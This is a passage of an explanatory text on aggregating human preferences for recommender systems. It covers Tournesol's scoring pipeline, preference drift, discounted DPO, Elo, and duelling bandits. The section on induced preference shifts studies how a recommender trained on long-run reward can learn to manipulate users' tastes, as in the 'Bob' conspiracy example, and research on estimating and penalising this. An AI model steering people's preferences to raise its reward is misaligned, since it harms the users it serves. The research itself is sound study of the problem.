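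Suppose someone has compared only two videos. The fitted scores are about 0.86 and −0.86 if they put the slider at 5, and 5 and −5 if they put it at 10. Doubling the slider position makes the gap almost six times as large because an answer at the end of the slider is consistent with any sufficiently large gap, and only the penalty keeps the scores finite. People who like to use the ends of a scale can therefore appear to have much stronger preferences.

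In this model, a video's fitted score can't fall if a contributor changes some of their answers in its favour and leaves the rest alone. Continuous answers, such as those given on a slider, contain more information than a choice between two options. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, continuous answers gave similar accuracy with far fewer comparisons than two-option answers, though the researchers warn that continuous answers may be more sensitive to noise.

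The software also estimates each score's uncertainty by measuring how far the score can move before the fit becomes clearly worse. It gives a contributor scores only for videos they have compared. Guessing their scores for other videos would use more data, but would also let an attacker influence videos they had never judged.

### Putting contributors on a common scale

Two contributors' scores aren't directly comparable yet. The penalty centres each person's scores on zero, so some superb documentaries will score negative for someone who compares only those, and some conspiracy videos will score positive for someone who compares only conspiracy videos.

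Solidago corrects this with videos that several people have scored. Its reference group is the 100 contributors who have compared the most videos among those with a trust of at least 0.1. Suppose a reference contributor gives video P a score of 3 and video Q a score of 1, while a new contributor gives them 1 and 0. The reference gap is twice as large, so the software doubles the new contributor's scores to 2 and 0. It then adds 1 to each, giving 3 and 1, which match the reference scores. A third video that the new contributor originally scored at 0.5 ends up at 2. With real data, the software makes these estimates from many pairs of videos and many reference contributors, then combines them with a variant of the median so that a few strange values can't distort the scale.

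This rescaling makes scores comparable by assuming that people who know the same videos care equally about the differences between them. Like other ways of comparing strength of feeling, this is partly a decision to treat people equally. The rescaling also gives the most active contributors a special role, because it adjusts everyone else's scores to match theirs.

Tournesol also corrects for which videos people choose to compare. Contributors mostly compare videos they consider good, so an average score on Tournesol means that a video is much better than a typical one on YouTube. But a video that nobody has compared gets a default score of zero, which would make it look as good as the average rated one. The software therefore shifts all scores upwards until about 15% of them are below zero. This assumes that 15% of the rated videos are less worthy of recommendation than a random YouTube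 video. Hoang and colleagues chose the figure partly by looking at the distribution of the resulting scores, without having anyone judge random videos.

Finally, the software divides the scores by a measure of their spread. Some scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so it uses a measure that the most extreme tenth of the scores can't inflate much.

### Why Tournesol uses the 20th percentile

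To combine the contributors' scores for a video, Solidago uses what Hoang and colleagues call a quadratically regularised quantile. If xᵤ is contributor u's score for the video and wᵤ is their voting right, the combined score ρ is the value of m that minimises

m²/(2L) + Σᵤ wᵤ h(m, xᵤ)

For a quantile α of at most one half, and leaving out the uncertainties, h is

- α/(1 − α) × (xᵤ − m) if m is below xᵤ,
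- m − xᵤ if m is above xᵤ.

Tournesol sets α at 0.2, which makes the first factor ¼. Each contributor who scores the video above m therefore pulls m up a quarter as hard as each contributor who scores it below m pulls m down. These forces balance when four contributors score the video above m for every one who scores it below, which puts m at the 20th percentile. The published formula has the two factors the other way round, which would give the 80th percentile, so the version here follows the paper's description in words. To include an uncertainty Δ, the software replaces each distance d with √(Δ² + d²) − Δ, which weakens the pull of contributors whose scores are uncertain.

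The term m²/(2L), with L set at 0.1, pulls the result towards zero. It matters most when few people have judged a video. Users see the score 100ρ/√(1 + ρ²), which lies between −100 and 100. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos that score below 20.

Hoang and colleagues chose a low quantile to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the contributors find excellent and half find very bad. To see the effect in the three-video example, suppose each user has a full vote and the software has recovered the values we used to study average welfare.

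| Rule | Mild majority: A, B, C | Keen majority: A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 | B in both cases |
| Median | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 | A in both cases |
| Average | 0.51, 0.949, 0.245 | 0.51, 0.10, 0.025 | B if mild, A if keen |

Video A scores zero at the 20th percentile because 49% of users value it at zero. With 100 full votes, the pull towards zero doesn't change any of these percentiles. Video B wins even when the majority is keen on A, although A's average welfare is then five times B's. Unlike the Borda count, the percentile rule would still pick B if C didn't exist.

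Taking a low quantile of contributors' scores protects a minority from a video it dislikes, however much the majority likes it, which gives the minority something close to a veto. If 70 contributors score an explainer about vaccines at 1 and 30 score it at −1, the combined score is −1, which Tournesol would display as −71. That would be a good result if the 30 had noticed a serious error, but a bad one if they simply disliked the conclusion.

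Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile α from 0.1 to 0.8 on 484 videos that had at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. Politicised videos and videos on polarising subjects, such as eating meat, were among those whose rank changed most. The choice of quantile therefore has a large effect on divisive subjects, where people are also least likely to agree on which quantile to use.

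### Judges who are careless, and judges who only look careless

Solidago reduces the influence of contributors whose scores are uncertain, but it doesn't try to work out who is a good judge. Other models do. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each judge u an accuracy γᵤ. In the logistic version of their model,

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

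Suppose i's true score is 1 higher than j's. A judge with an accuracy of 2 prefers i 88% of the time, one with an accuracy of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and one with an accuracy of −2 prefers it only 12% of the time. A judge who is wrong that often must know the right answer and be giving the opposite one, so the model reverses their answers and learns as much from them as from the judge with an accuracy of 2.

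The fitting procedure adjusts the scores while holding the accuracies fixed, then adjusts the accuracies while holding the scores fixed, and repeats. Jin and colleagues prove that this converges to the true values, up to statistical error, if it starts close enough to them. On real data about the difficulty of English texts and the populations of countries, their method outperformed existing ones.

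Unlike those tasks, a question about which video is better may have no right answer. In the three-video example, the 51 users and the 49 users agree about B and C but disagree about A. The model fits these answers best when it gives the 51 a high positive accuracy and the 49 a negative one. It then counts the 49 users' preference for B and C over A as evidence in favour of A. A model in which people differ only in accuracy has no other way to explain a group with different tastes. Tournesol also lets contributors judge criteria such as whether a video is factually reliable, and accuracy estimates are much safer for those than for whether a video deserves a wide audience.

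### Contributors who lie

With 100 contributors and a plain average, one person who reports a score of 1,000 raises the result by about 10. Hoang and colleagues prove that in Solidago, a contributor with a full vote can move a video's combined score by at most L = 0.1 through the aggregation step, whatever they report. Two contributors can therefore raise a video's displayed score to 19.6 at most, just below the threshold for recommendation. The same limit applies to any number of untrusted accounts if no trusted contributor has judged the video, because those accounts share two votes.

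Fake accounts can do more to bury a video than to promote one. If ten trusted people have judged a video, fake accounts can hold 3 of the 13 votes, or 23%, which is enough for the 20th percentile to fall among the fake scores. Once 14 trusted people have judged it, the fake accounts' share drops below 20%, though they can still lower the score.

People may also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a method as strategyproof if no judge can gain by answering according to false preferences, whatever data the others provide. A weaker version allows a gain of at most ε. The definition covers judges who consistently pretend to have other preferences, but not those who change individual answers afterwards, because such changes would be hard to distinguish from corrections of mistakes.

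A plain quantile meets the stricter definition in one simple case, where a contributor cares about a single video and wants its combined score to be as close as possible to their own. If the combined score is lower than theirs, their score already has its full upward effect, so exaggerating it would not help them, whereas it would under a plain average.

But contributors may care more about which video comes first. In the mild-majority version of the three-video example, the 20th percentile puts B ahead of A. If 21 of the 51 users who prefer A report a score of −1 for B and C, instead of their true values of 0.9 and 0, the 20th percentile for both videos falls below zero and A wins. No single user could do this alone, but a group of just over a fifth of users can. Some temptation to lie is unavoidable. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more items can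 win, any rule that doesn't use chance must either let one person decide everything or sometimes reward a voter for lying.

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) called the algorithm in an earlier version of the platform "somewhat strategyproof" because every contributor pulled on the scores with the same limited force. The Solidago paper proves limits on influence for separate steps but offers no guarantee for the whole pipeline. For example, an attacker might become one of the 100 reference contributors and distort everyone else's scale.

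### Tests and deployment

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users. In one experiment, 30 users judged 50 videos. The honest users had similar but not identical tastes, and the dishonest ones gave scores opposite to the shared taste. The researchers varied the proportion of honest users and measured the correlation between the true scores and the computed ones. With a small L, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were dishonest, partly because of the trusted accounts, which the researchers assumed were all honest. With a larger L, the scores were more accurate when most users were honest, but less resistant to attack.

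A second experiment, with 100 videos, studied users who prefer to judge videos they like. This bias made the computed scores less accurate, especially when the researchers restricted the rescaling step so tightly that it had almost no effect.

Both experiments combined users' scores with the median, so they didn't test the 0.2 quantile that Tournesol uses. The simulated attackers were unsophisticated. They disliked whatever the others liked, but didn't coordinate against particular videos or try to manipulate the scale. Neither experiment compared the pipeline with a single model fitted to the pooled data, so they don't show how much accuracy a platform gains or loses by learning each person's preferences first.

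By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user, and the average video appeared in about 11. A full update took 40 minutes on Tournesol's small server, so contributors couldn't immediately see the effect of their answers. In May 2026, Tournesol updated the browser extension that shows its recommendations on YouTube's home page. It was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens".

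These figures show that volunteers can run such a system at a modest scale, but not whether it helps viewers. Hoang and colleagues say that they didn't collect feedback systematically, though several active users welcomed the new software. They also list Tournesol's effect on what people watch as a question for future experiments. Even if people watched more of the recommended videos, researchers would still need to find out whether those people were better off.

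### Who takes part and who sets the parameters

A rule can treat every participant equally and still represent the public badly if the participants are unusual. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that requiring a trusted email address excluded most potential contributors. The Tournesol team maintained the list of trusted domains by hand, including those of a Swiss university, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. Vouching lets in other people, but mainly those who know an existing participant. In the 2024 paper, Hoang and colleagues suspect "large biases in the population of contributors".

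One remedy they suggest is to predict how people who don't take part would have voted, which in effect gives more votes to contributors from under-represented groups. But attackers would then have a reason to claim they belong to those groups. Another remedy is to let people delegate their votes to contributors they trust, which would increase participation without asking everyone to compare videos.

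The food-rescue project had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its participants had volunteered in response to an email, and all but one were white. The people who eat the donated food didn't take part because, according to Lee and colleagues, the nonprofit had no contact details for them and these people had no experience of how donations were allocated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

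Contributors decide how good each video is, but the Tournesol team decides how to count their answers. Several of the team's settings are choices about values as much as about engineering:

| Setting | Tournesol's value | What changing it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.2 | How large a minority can hold a video back |
| Largest effect of one full vote (L) | 0.1 | How many people it takes to promote a video |
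| Extra votes for untrusted accounts | 2, plus a tenth of the trusted votes | How open the platform is to newcomers and attackers |
| Weight of a private judgement | 0.5 | How much people lose by hiding controversial opinions |
| Share of rated videos assumed worse than a random one | 15% | How far being rated at all helps a video |

Hoang and colleagues publish these values and the code, so outsiders can check and criticise them. The researchers chose several of the values by examining the distribution of scores on Tournesol. The distribution can show whether a setting produces a sensible spread, but not whether a fifth of contributors should be able to hold a video back. Contributors could vote on such questions too, but someone would have to choose the voting rule.

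*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 papers on involving the public in AI design and finds that most projects consult people about particular parameters but don't let them make the key design decisions. Lee and colleagues went further than most by letting participants set each group's voting weight, but the researchers still chose the Borda count and the final list of factors.

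*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a more basic criticism. It argues that methods based on individual preferences can hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Its example is the algorithms that assign students to schools. A family can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to demand better schools. Similarly, a Tournesol user can't use the slider to say that neither video deserves a wide audience.

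## How are judgements that have gone out of date handled?

A comparison records what somebody preferred on a particular day. Most of the methods covered so far give an answer from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning, so a platform can keep optimising for preferences that nobody has any more. Preference drift is any change in the preferences the platform is trying to measure, whatever the cause.

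### Three causes of drift

People's tastes change over time. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, give the example of someone who loves action films when young and moves towards drama with age. They also note that people's use of rating scales changes, so a strict viewer who once gave the best films 3 out of 5 may become more generous. Comparisons largely avoid this second problem, just as they avoid differences in how different people use the scale.

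The mix of people giving judgements can also change. A platform that starts with students and later attracts their parents will collect different answers each year, even if no individual changes their mind.

Items and their context also change. A video explaining the tax rules gets worse on the day the rules change, though the file is identical. Demand for Christmas songs comes and goes every year. (Recommenders can also change people's preferences themselves, which raises separate problems.)

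Each cause calls for a different treatment of old data. If people have changed, their old answers are misleading. If only the mix of people has changed, each old answer still describes the person who gave it, but the platform needs to weight the answers differently. For Christmas songs, answers from last December are better evidence than answers from last month. Most of the methods below give recent answers more weight regardless of the cause.

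### Scores that change over time

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score that depends on the time t:

P(i beats j at time t) = σ(sᵢ(t) − sⱼ(t))

Most videos would have too few comparisons in a single week for a platform to fit new scores from that week alone. The method in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses comparisons from neighbouring weeks as well. To estimate the scores for week 30, it gives the most weight to comparisons from week 30, slightly less to those from weeks 29 and 31, and so on, then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted counts. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall off. The researchers choose it by checking how well each value predicts comparisons left out of the fit. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) uses similar smoothing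 but computes the scores from a random walk between items.

The method assumes that win rates change smoothly, and it needs more data than a model with fixed scores. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many.

Bong and colleagues' method estimates the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the win rates at each moment, counting every pair equally, and doesn't assume that the model is correct. These scores rank items in the same order as their current Borda scores. Letting the scores vary over time affects which judgements count, but the voting rule is still Borda count.

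### Discounting old answers

To rank today's feed, a platform has only past comparisons to work with. It can multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

L(s) = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

Here T is the current time step, t is the step in which the person answered, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Answers from the current step have a weight of 1, those from one step earlier γ, and those from two steps earlier γ². As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

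Suppose users compare a baking video with one rival 20 times a week. The baking video wins 70% of the comparisons for the first 40 weeks but only 40% in the 10 weeks after that, so the rival should now rank first. With just two videos, the fitted model's predicted win rate for each video equals its weighted share of wins.

| Weighting | Estimated share of wins after 10 weeks | Weeks until the estimate falls below 50% | Equivalent weeks of data | Standard error, in percentage points |
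|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 64% | 81 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Discount of 0.95 a week | 57% | 20 | 33 | 1.9 |
| Discount of 0.85 a week | 46% | 7 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Last 10 weeks only | 40% | 7 | 10 | 3.5 |

The fourth column gives the number of equally weighted weeks that would produce about the same amount of noise. For a long history, this number is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

With a discount of 0.95, the baking video still ranks first after ten weeks, and the order takes another ten weeks to correct. A discount of 0.85 corrects it after seven weeks in total, but leaves only about 12 weeks' worth of data, so even in week ten there is a 9% chance that noise will push the estimate back above 50%.

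The extra noise also affects videos whose popularity hasn't changed. If preferences between another pair of videos have stayed at 52–48 for all 50 weeks, equal weights put the two in the wrong order 10% of the time, and a discount of 0.85 does so 26% of the time. The best discount depends on how fast preferences change and how many answers the platform collects. With 2,000 comparisons a week instead of 20, the platform could discount old answers heavily and still have little noise.

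### Non-Stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this discount to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot's policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy itself as a source of scores. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, answer a to prompt x has the score

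r(x, a) = τ ln(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x))

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the old one, and τ sets the penalty for departing from it. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. Non-Stationary DPO also multiplies each comparison's term by γ^(T − t − 1).

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple class of policies, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of d features. Let θₜ be the ideal weights at time t. The proof assumes a known limit B on the total distance that these weights travel:

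Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B

The weights may change gradually or all at once. If developers set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), the new policy's expected reward falls short of the ideal current policy's by at most the order of d√B/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Faster drift requires a lower γ.

The guarantee is most useful when preferences change for a while and then settle. If they keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to T. So does n, because the proof assumes a steady supply of answers. The bound then grows with time instead of shrinking. This makes sense, because γ stays constant and only a fixed amount of recent data has much influence.

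In a synthetic experiment, preferences stayed the same for 33 steps, shifted over the next 33, and then stayed at their new values. Every γ between 0.5 and 0.97 gave correct predictions for over 80% of current preferences. The formula from the proof gives a γ of about 0.94 for this experiment.

The researchers also trained Llama 2, an open language model, on three kinds of data with simulated drift. In one, the preferences came from surveys and shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-Stationary DPO predicted over 60% of the second country's preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn about the drift, made little difference.

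In another test, the automated judge supplying the labels was replaced by a different one partway through. Discounting older labels helped most when the judges disagreed about most pairs and the switch came late, with a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the two methods. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, the new judge supplies only 20% of the labels, but a discount of 0.95 gives them 65% of the weight. When there was no drift, the two methods did equally well.

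These results show that discounting works when drift is strong and recent answers are reliable. They don't show how much real preferences drift, because the researchers created the drift. For the third dataset, the researchers also set γ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a platform wouldn't normally know. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites the method among proposed improvements to DPO.

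### Sliding windows and change detection

A sliding window gives equal weight to all answers from a recent period and ignores the rest. In the baking example, a ten-week window gives the right answer because its length happens to match the time since the change. A 30-week window would have estimated 60%. Window length also mattered in Son and colleagues' synthetic test. A window of 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, worked best. Longer windows included conflicting answers, and a window of 10 steps slowed training. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting.

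With change detection, the platform looks for evidence of a break and then discards all earlier judgements. The baking video normally wins 14 of its 20 weekly comparisons, but in the first week after the change it wins about 8. An unchanged video would do that badly in only 0.5% of weeks, so the platform could react after one week. But if it monitored 1,000 unchanged videos this way, about five would set off a false alarm every week. Waiting for a second bad week would remove nearly all of these false alarms but delay the response by a week. Gradual drift is harder to detect because there is no clear break.

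### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system for chess that updates scores after every game. In a recommender, each comparison would count as a game. If y is 1 when item i wins and 0 when it loses, the update is

sᵢ ← sᵢ + μ[y − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)]

and sⱼ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Surprising results move the scores furthest. As Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, explains, each update is a small step towards a higher Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, using one comparison at a time.

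A larger step size μ makes scores adjust faster but increases their random error, the same tradeoff that γ controls. On average, a score covers 63% of the distance to its correct value in about 4/μ comparisons, and the variance of its random error settles at about μ/2. With μ at 0.115 (20 points per game on the chess scale), covering that distance takes 35 comparisons, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.24. Tripling μ reduces the number of comparisons to 12 but raises the standard deviation to 0.42.

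Many videos would never reach that point. The average video on Tournesol had appeared in about 11 comparisons by 2024. With μ at 0.115, 11 comparisons would move a new video's score only 27% of the way from its starting value. Similarly, Szczecinski found that after six years of FIFA's Elo-based ranking, the scores of most men's national football teams still hadn't converged.

Elo also discounts old judgements by the number of later comparisons instead of by time, so a video that nobody has compared since 2024 keeps its 2024 score. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compares Elo with Glicko, a later system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The uncertainty grows while a player is inactive, so the next few results move the rating further.

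### Non-stationary duelling bandits

If nobody has compared a video for a year, reweighting old answers can't show that people have come to like it. The platform has to ask again, which means showing users some items that may be poor. Researchers study this problem as duelling bandits. In each round, an algorithm shows two items and records which one the user prefers. The goal is to find the best item while showing as few bad ones as possible. In the non-stationary version, the win rates can change between rounds.

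Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure success by dynamic regret, which compares the items shown with the best item at that moment. If the current best item would beat both of them 60% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.1. With M items, T rounds and S stable periods between changes, their algorithm keeps total regret to the order of

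√(S × M × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. In words, average regret per round falls towards zero as long as changes are rare compared with the number of rounds. With 10 items, 5 stable periods and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives about 2,200, or 0.02 per round.

The algorithm has two players. Each picks one of the two items to be compared and earns a point if its item wins. Both players gradually put more weight on items that win. In every round, they also give each item a small share of the total weight, so an item that has lost weight can regain it quickly if it starts winning again. Mutation serves the same purpose in Brandl and Brandt's urn.

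The algorithm needs to know S in advance to get the best guarantee, which *ANACONDA* (2022) criticises as highly impractical. The paper also objects to counting every change in the win rates, since many changes make no practical difference. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) count a shift only when every item has done badly for some period since the last shift. Their algorithm needs no advance knowledge of these shifts, provided that at every moment the items have a consistent order and their win rates are related in a regular way.

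They prove that no algorithm can give such a guarantee without those conditions. Suppose that in each round, at random, everybody prefers either video 1 to video 3 or the reverse, while video 2 almost ties with both. Users would lose almost nothing if they were always shown video 2. But every pair splits 50–50 over time, so no algorithm can identify the safe video, and in the worst case total regret is at least T/8. Because the preferences flip at random, this example is more like a change of mood than a lasting change of taste.

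These results compare items with the Condorcet winner. For the Borda winner, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) proves that the best possible guarantee is of order S^(1/3) M^(1/3) T^(2/3). If the number of changes stays fixed, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four for the Condorcet winner. To estimate Borda scores, an algorithm has to compare items with random alternatives, including bad ones. The Borda rule, which Bradley-Terry models apply by default, is therefore harder to keep up to date in this setting.

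### When the audience changes and nobody's tastes do

Suppose 80% of students and 30% of parents prefer a gaming video to a gardening video. If students make up 60% of users and parents the rest, the gaming video wins 60% of comparisons. Two years later, students make up only 35% of users, and the gaming video wins 47.5%. The majority preference has flipped, although every individual would still give the same answer.

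Discounting would eventually correct the ranking, but it would throw away answers that are still good. A platform that knows which group each judge belongs to can instead estimate the win rate within each group from all its data, then combine the two rates according to the groups' current shares of users. This corrects the ranking immediately and adds little noise. The shares should describe the platform's users, not the people who answer its questions. If the platform has a separate model for each person, it can remove the models of people who have left.

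When comparisons come from anonymous users, a platform can't tell whether people's tastes have changed or the audience has. In Son and colleagues' survey data, for example, Americans gradually adopting German opinions would produce the same pattern as Germans gradually replacing Americans in the audience. To find out which has happened, a platform could ask some of the same people the same questions a year later. If they mostly give the same answers as before, the audience has changed.

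### Letting users say what has changed

Users usually know when their interests have changed, and in 2026 platforms gave them more ways to say so. In February, Meta added a feature called Dear Algo to Threads, its text-based social network. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, users begin a public post with "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of. The request adjusts their feed for three days.

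Facebook followed on 13 October with a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The prompts cover both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos (MediaPost, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*, 2026).

Instagram shows users a list of the topics that its system predicts will interest them. Ranking systems represent posts by numbers that people can't interpret, but Instagram explains that language models can now describe clusters of similar posts in ordinary words, so users can understand and correct the list.

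A less selective option is to reset a user's recommendations, which Instagram has allowed since 2024. The system then starts learning again from new behaviour. This suits people who want to start over, but it also discards inferences that were still right, and the system can still relearn an interest the user wanted to drop.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. Someone might read about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it, then get good news and tell the platform they want to see no more about it. If they then open one related article, should the topic come back? Meta says that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, but that doesn't answer the question.

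Discounting older evidence worsens the conflict between a user's instruction and their clicks if the system treats the instruction as ordinary evidence. With a discount of 0.9 a day, the instruction keeps only 35% of its weight after ten days, while each new click has full weight. The clicks would gradually override the instruction without the user being notified.

When a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, Trattner wants that choice to last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms should also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and explain what they will recommend instead. Softer requests to "show less" could adapt to behaviour, as long as users understand this. Trattner suggests testing platforms to see whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears.

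The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. But Trattner notes that neither rule creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

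Instructions can go out of date as well. Someone who excludes football before an exam may want it back in the summer, and may forget that they ever excluded it. There is still a good case for letting an instruction override clicks until it expires. In an instruction, users say directly what they want to see, whereas they open articles for many reasons, including worry and a wish to check the facts. Users can also lift an exclusion that has lasted too long, but they have no reliable way to keep a topic out if clicks can cancel the exclusion. If the platform suspects that a user has changed their mind, it can ask whether they still want the exclusion.

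## What if the recommender changes the preferences it learns from?

What people watch affects what they like, and on many platforms a recommender chooses most of what they watch. An induced preference shift is the part of a change in preferences that the recommender causes. Suppose a platform shows everyone more cooking videos, some users come to like them, and the next month's comparisons favour cooking. A system that gives recent answers more weight will then show even more cooking. It is tracking current preferences accurately, but it caused the change in them. It also gives less weight to the older answers, which recorded what people wanted before.

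A similar loop can start by accident. In spring 2022 a large Chinese short-video platform ran a one-week campaign against late-night viewing. Celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to bed, and between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised night-time use by 14.75%, and eight weeks later use was still 3.6% higher. By then the boost had long since ended, but the users' feeds now contained a larger share of games and anime and a smaller share of books and news.

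Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that their responses to the reminders supplied the evidence. If so, the campaign revealed an existing taste rather than creating a new one. Researchers can't easily tell the two apart from viewing records alone. Users also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the users had changed.

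### Why a total over time can reward influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user called Bob. At first Bob hates conspiracy videos and values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If a system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three. The highest-scoring policy over any period of three or more steps is therefore to convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

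The recommender loses reward once when it changes Bob, then gains reward repeatedly afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting in which a user has two possible states of mind and can move irreversibly from one to the other. If the user's average reward after the move can be higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period causes the move.

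A recommender can learn to change users' tastes without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions produce the highest total score, and changing users' tastes may be part of such a sequence. Counting only the user's next reaction would protect Bob, because his first video scores −100, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and only a total over a longer period includes that loss. YouTube explored longer-term totals partly for this reason.

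It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. X's formula predicts reactions to individual posts, but if a platform tests several versions of such a formula and keeps the one that brings the most users back, it may select a version that succeeds by changing their tastes.

### A model of tastes that follow recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study users who move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A user's tastes at time t are a list of numbers pₜ, an item's features are a list qₜ, and both lists have length 1 as vectors. The user's affinity for the item is the dot product pₜ · qₜ, which lies between −1 and 1. After seeing the item, the user's tastes become

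p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η (pₜ · qₜ) qₜ, divided by its own length to give pₜ₊₁

η sets how impressionable the user is. Suppose it is 0.2, and a user has an affinity of 0.6 for a pure cooking video, (1, 0), and 0.8 for a pure football video, (0, 1). If the platform shows the cooking video, the cooking entry rises by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, giving (0.72, 0.8). Dividing this vector by its length, 1.076, gives the user's new tastes, (0.67, 0.74).

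| Cooking videos shown | Affinity for cooking | Affinity for football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

After two cooking videos, the user would answer "cooking or football?" differently. Each step divides the tangent of the angle between the user's tastes and the item by 1 + η, so those tastes approach the item quickly. Someone who starts with an affinity of −0.6 for cooking moves just as fast in the opposite direction.

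Regret here is the total shortfall from perfect affinity, or the sum of 1 − pₜ · qₜ over all recommendations. If the platform keeps showing one item to a user whose initial affinity for it is a, and a is positive, the regret never exceeds

(1 + η)² / (η² + 2η) × (1/a² − 1)

For the user in the table, this limit is 5.8. The actual total is about 1.8, however many cooking videos the platform shows. Average regret per recommendation therefore falls towards zero, even though the system never learned that the user preferred football. It only had to find something the user mildly liked and repeat it. The model does not account for real users getting bored.

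Dean and Morgenstern then ask how a platform could avoid changing a user's tastes. Always showing the item closest to the user's original tastes doesn't work, because the tastes drift towards that item. Choosing at random between several items can work. For example, if two items lie 30 degrees either side of the user's tastes, showing each half the time pulls the tastes equally in both directions. They prove that a platform with a varied enough catalogue can choose probabilities that very likely keep tastes close to the original, provided that users become less impressionable over time. However, the platform has to know the original tastes, and the recommendations it makes to learn them also change them.

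### Predicting shifts before releasing a recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. All the users in the experiments are simulated, so the researchers could check their estimates against the users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

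Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the users all start near 130 degrees. At each step, a user receives a selection of items and picks one, usually one close to their preference. They then adjust their preference, weighing what they like now against what they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily. Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

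The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how users choose turns those preferences into a prediction of the next pick. The network learns by improving these predictions, so it needs no direct data on preferences. The program tests a new recommender by generating a selection from it, simulating the user's pick, adding both to the history and repeating. The network estimated preferences almost as accurately as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change.

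A shift also needs a baseline. The researchers use the preferences that users would have developed with a recommender that shows random items, as an approximation to having no recommender. They then train the new recommender to maximise

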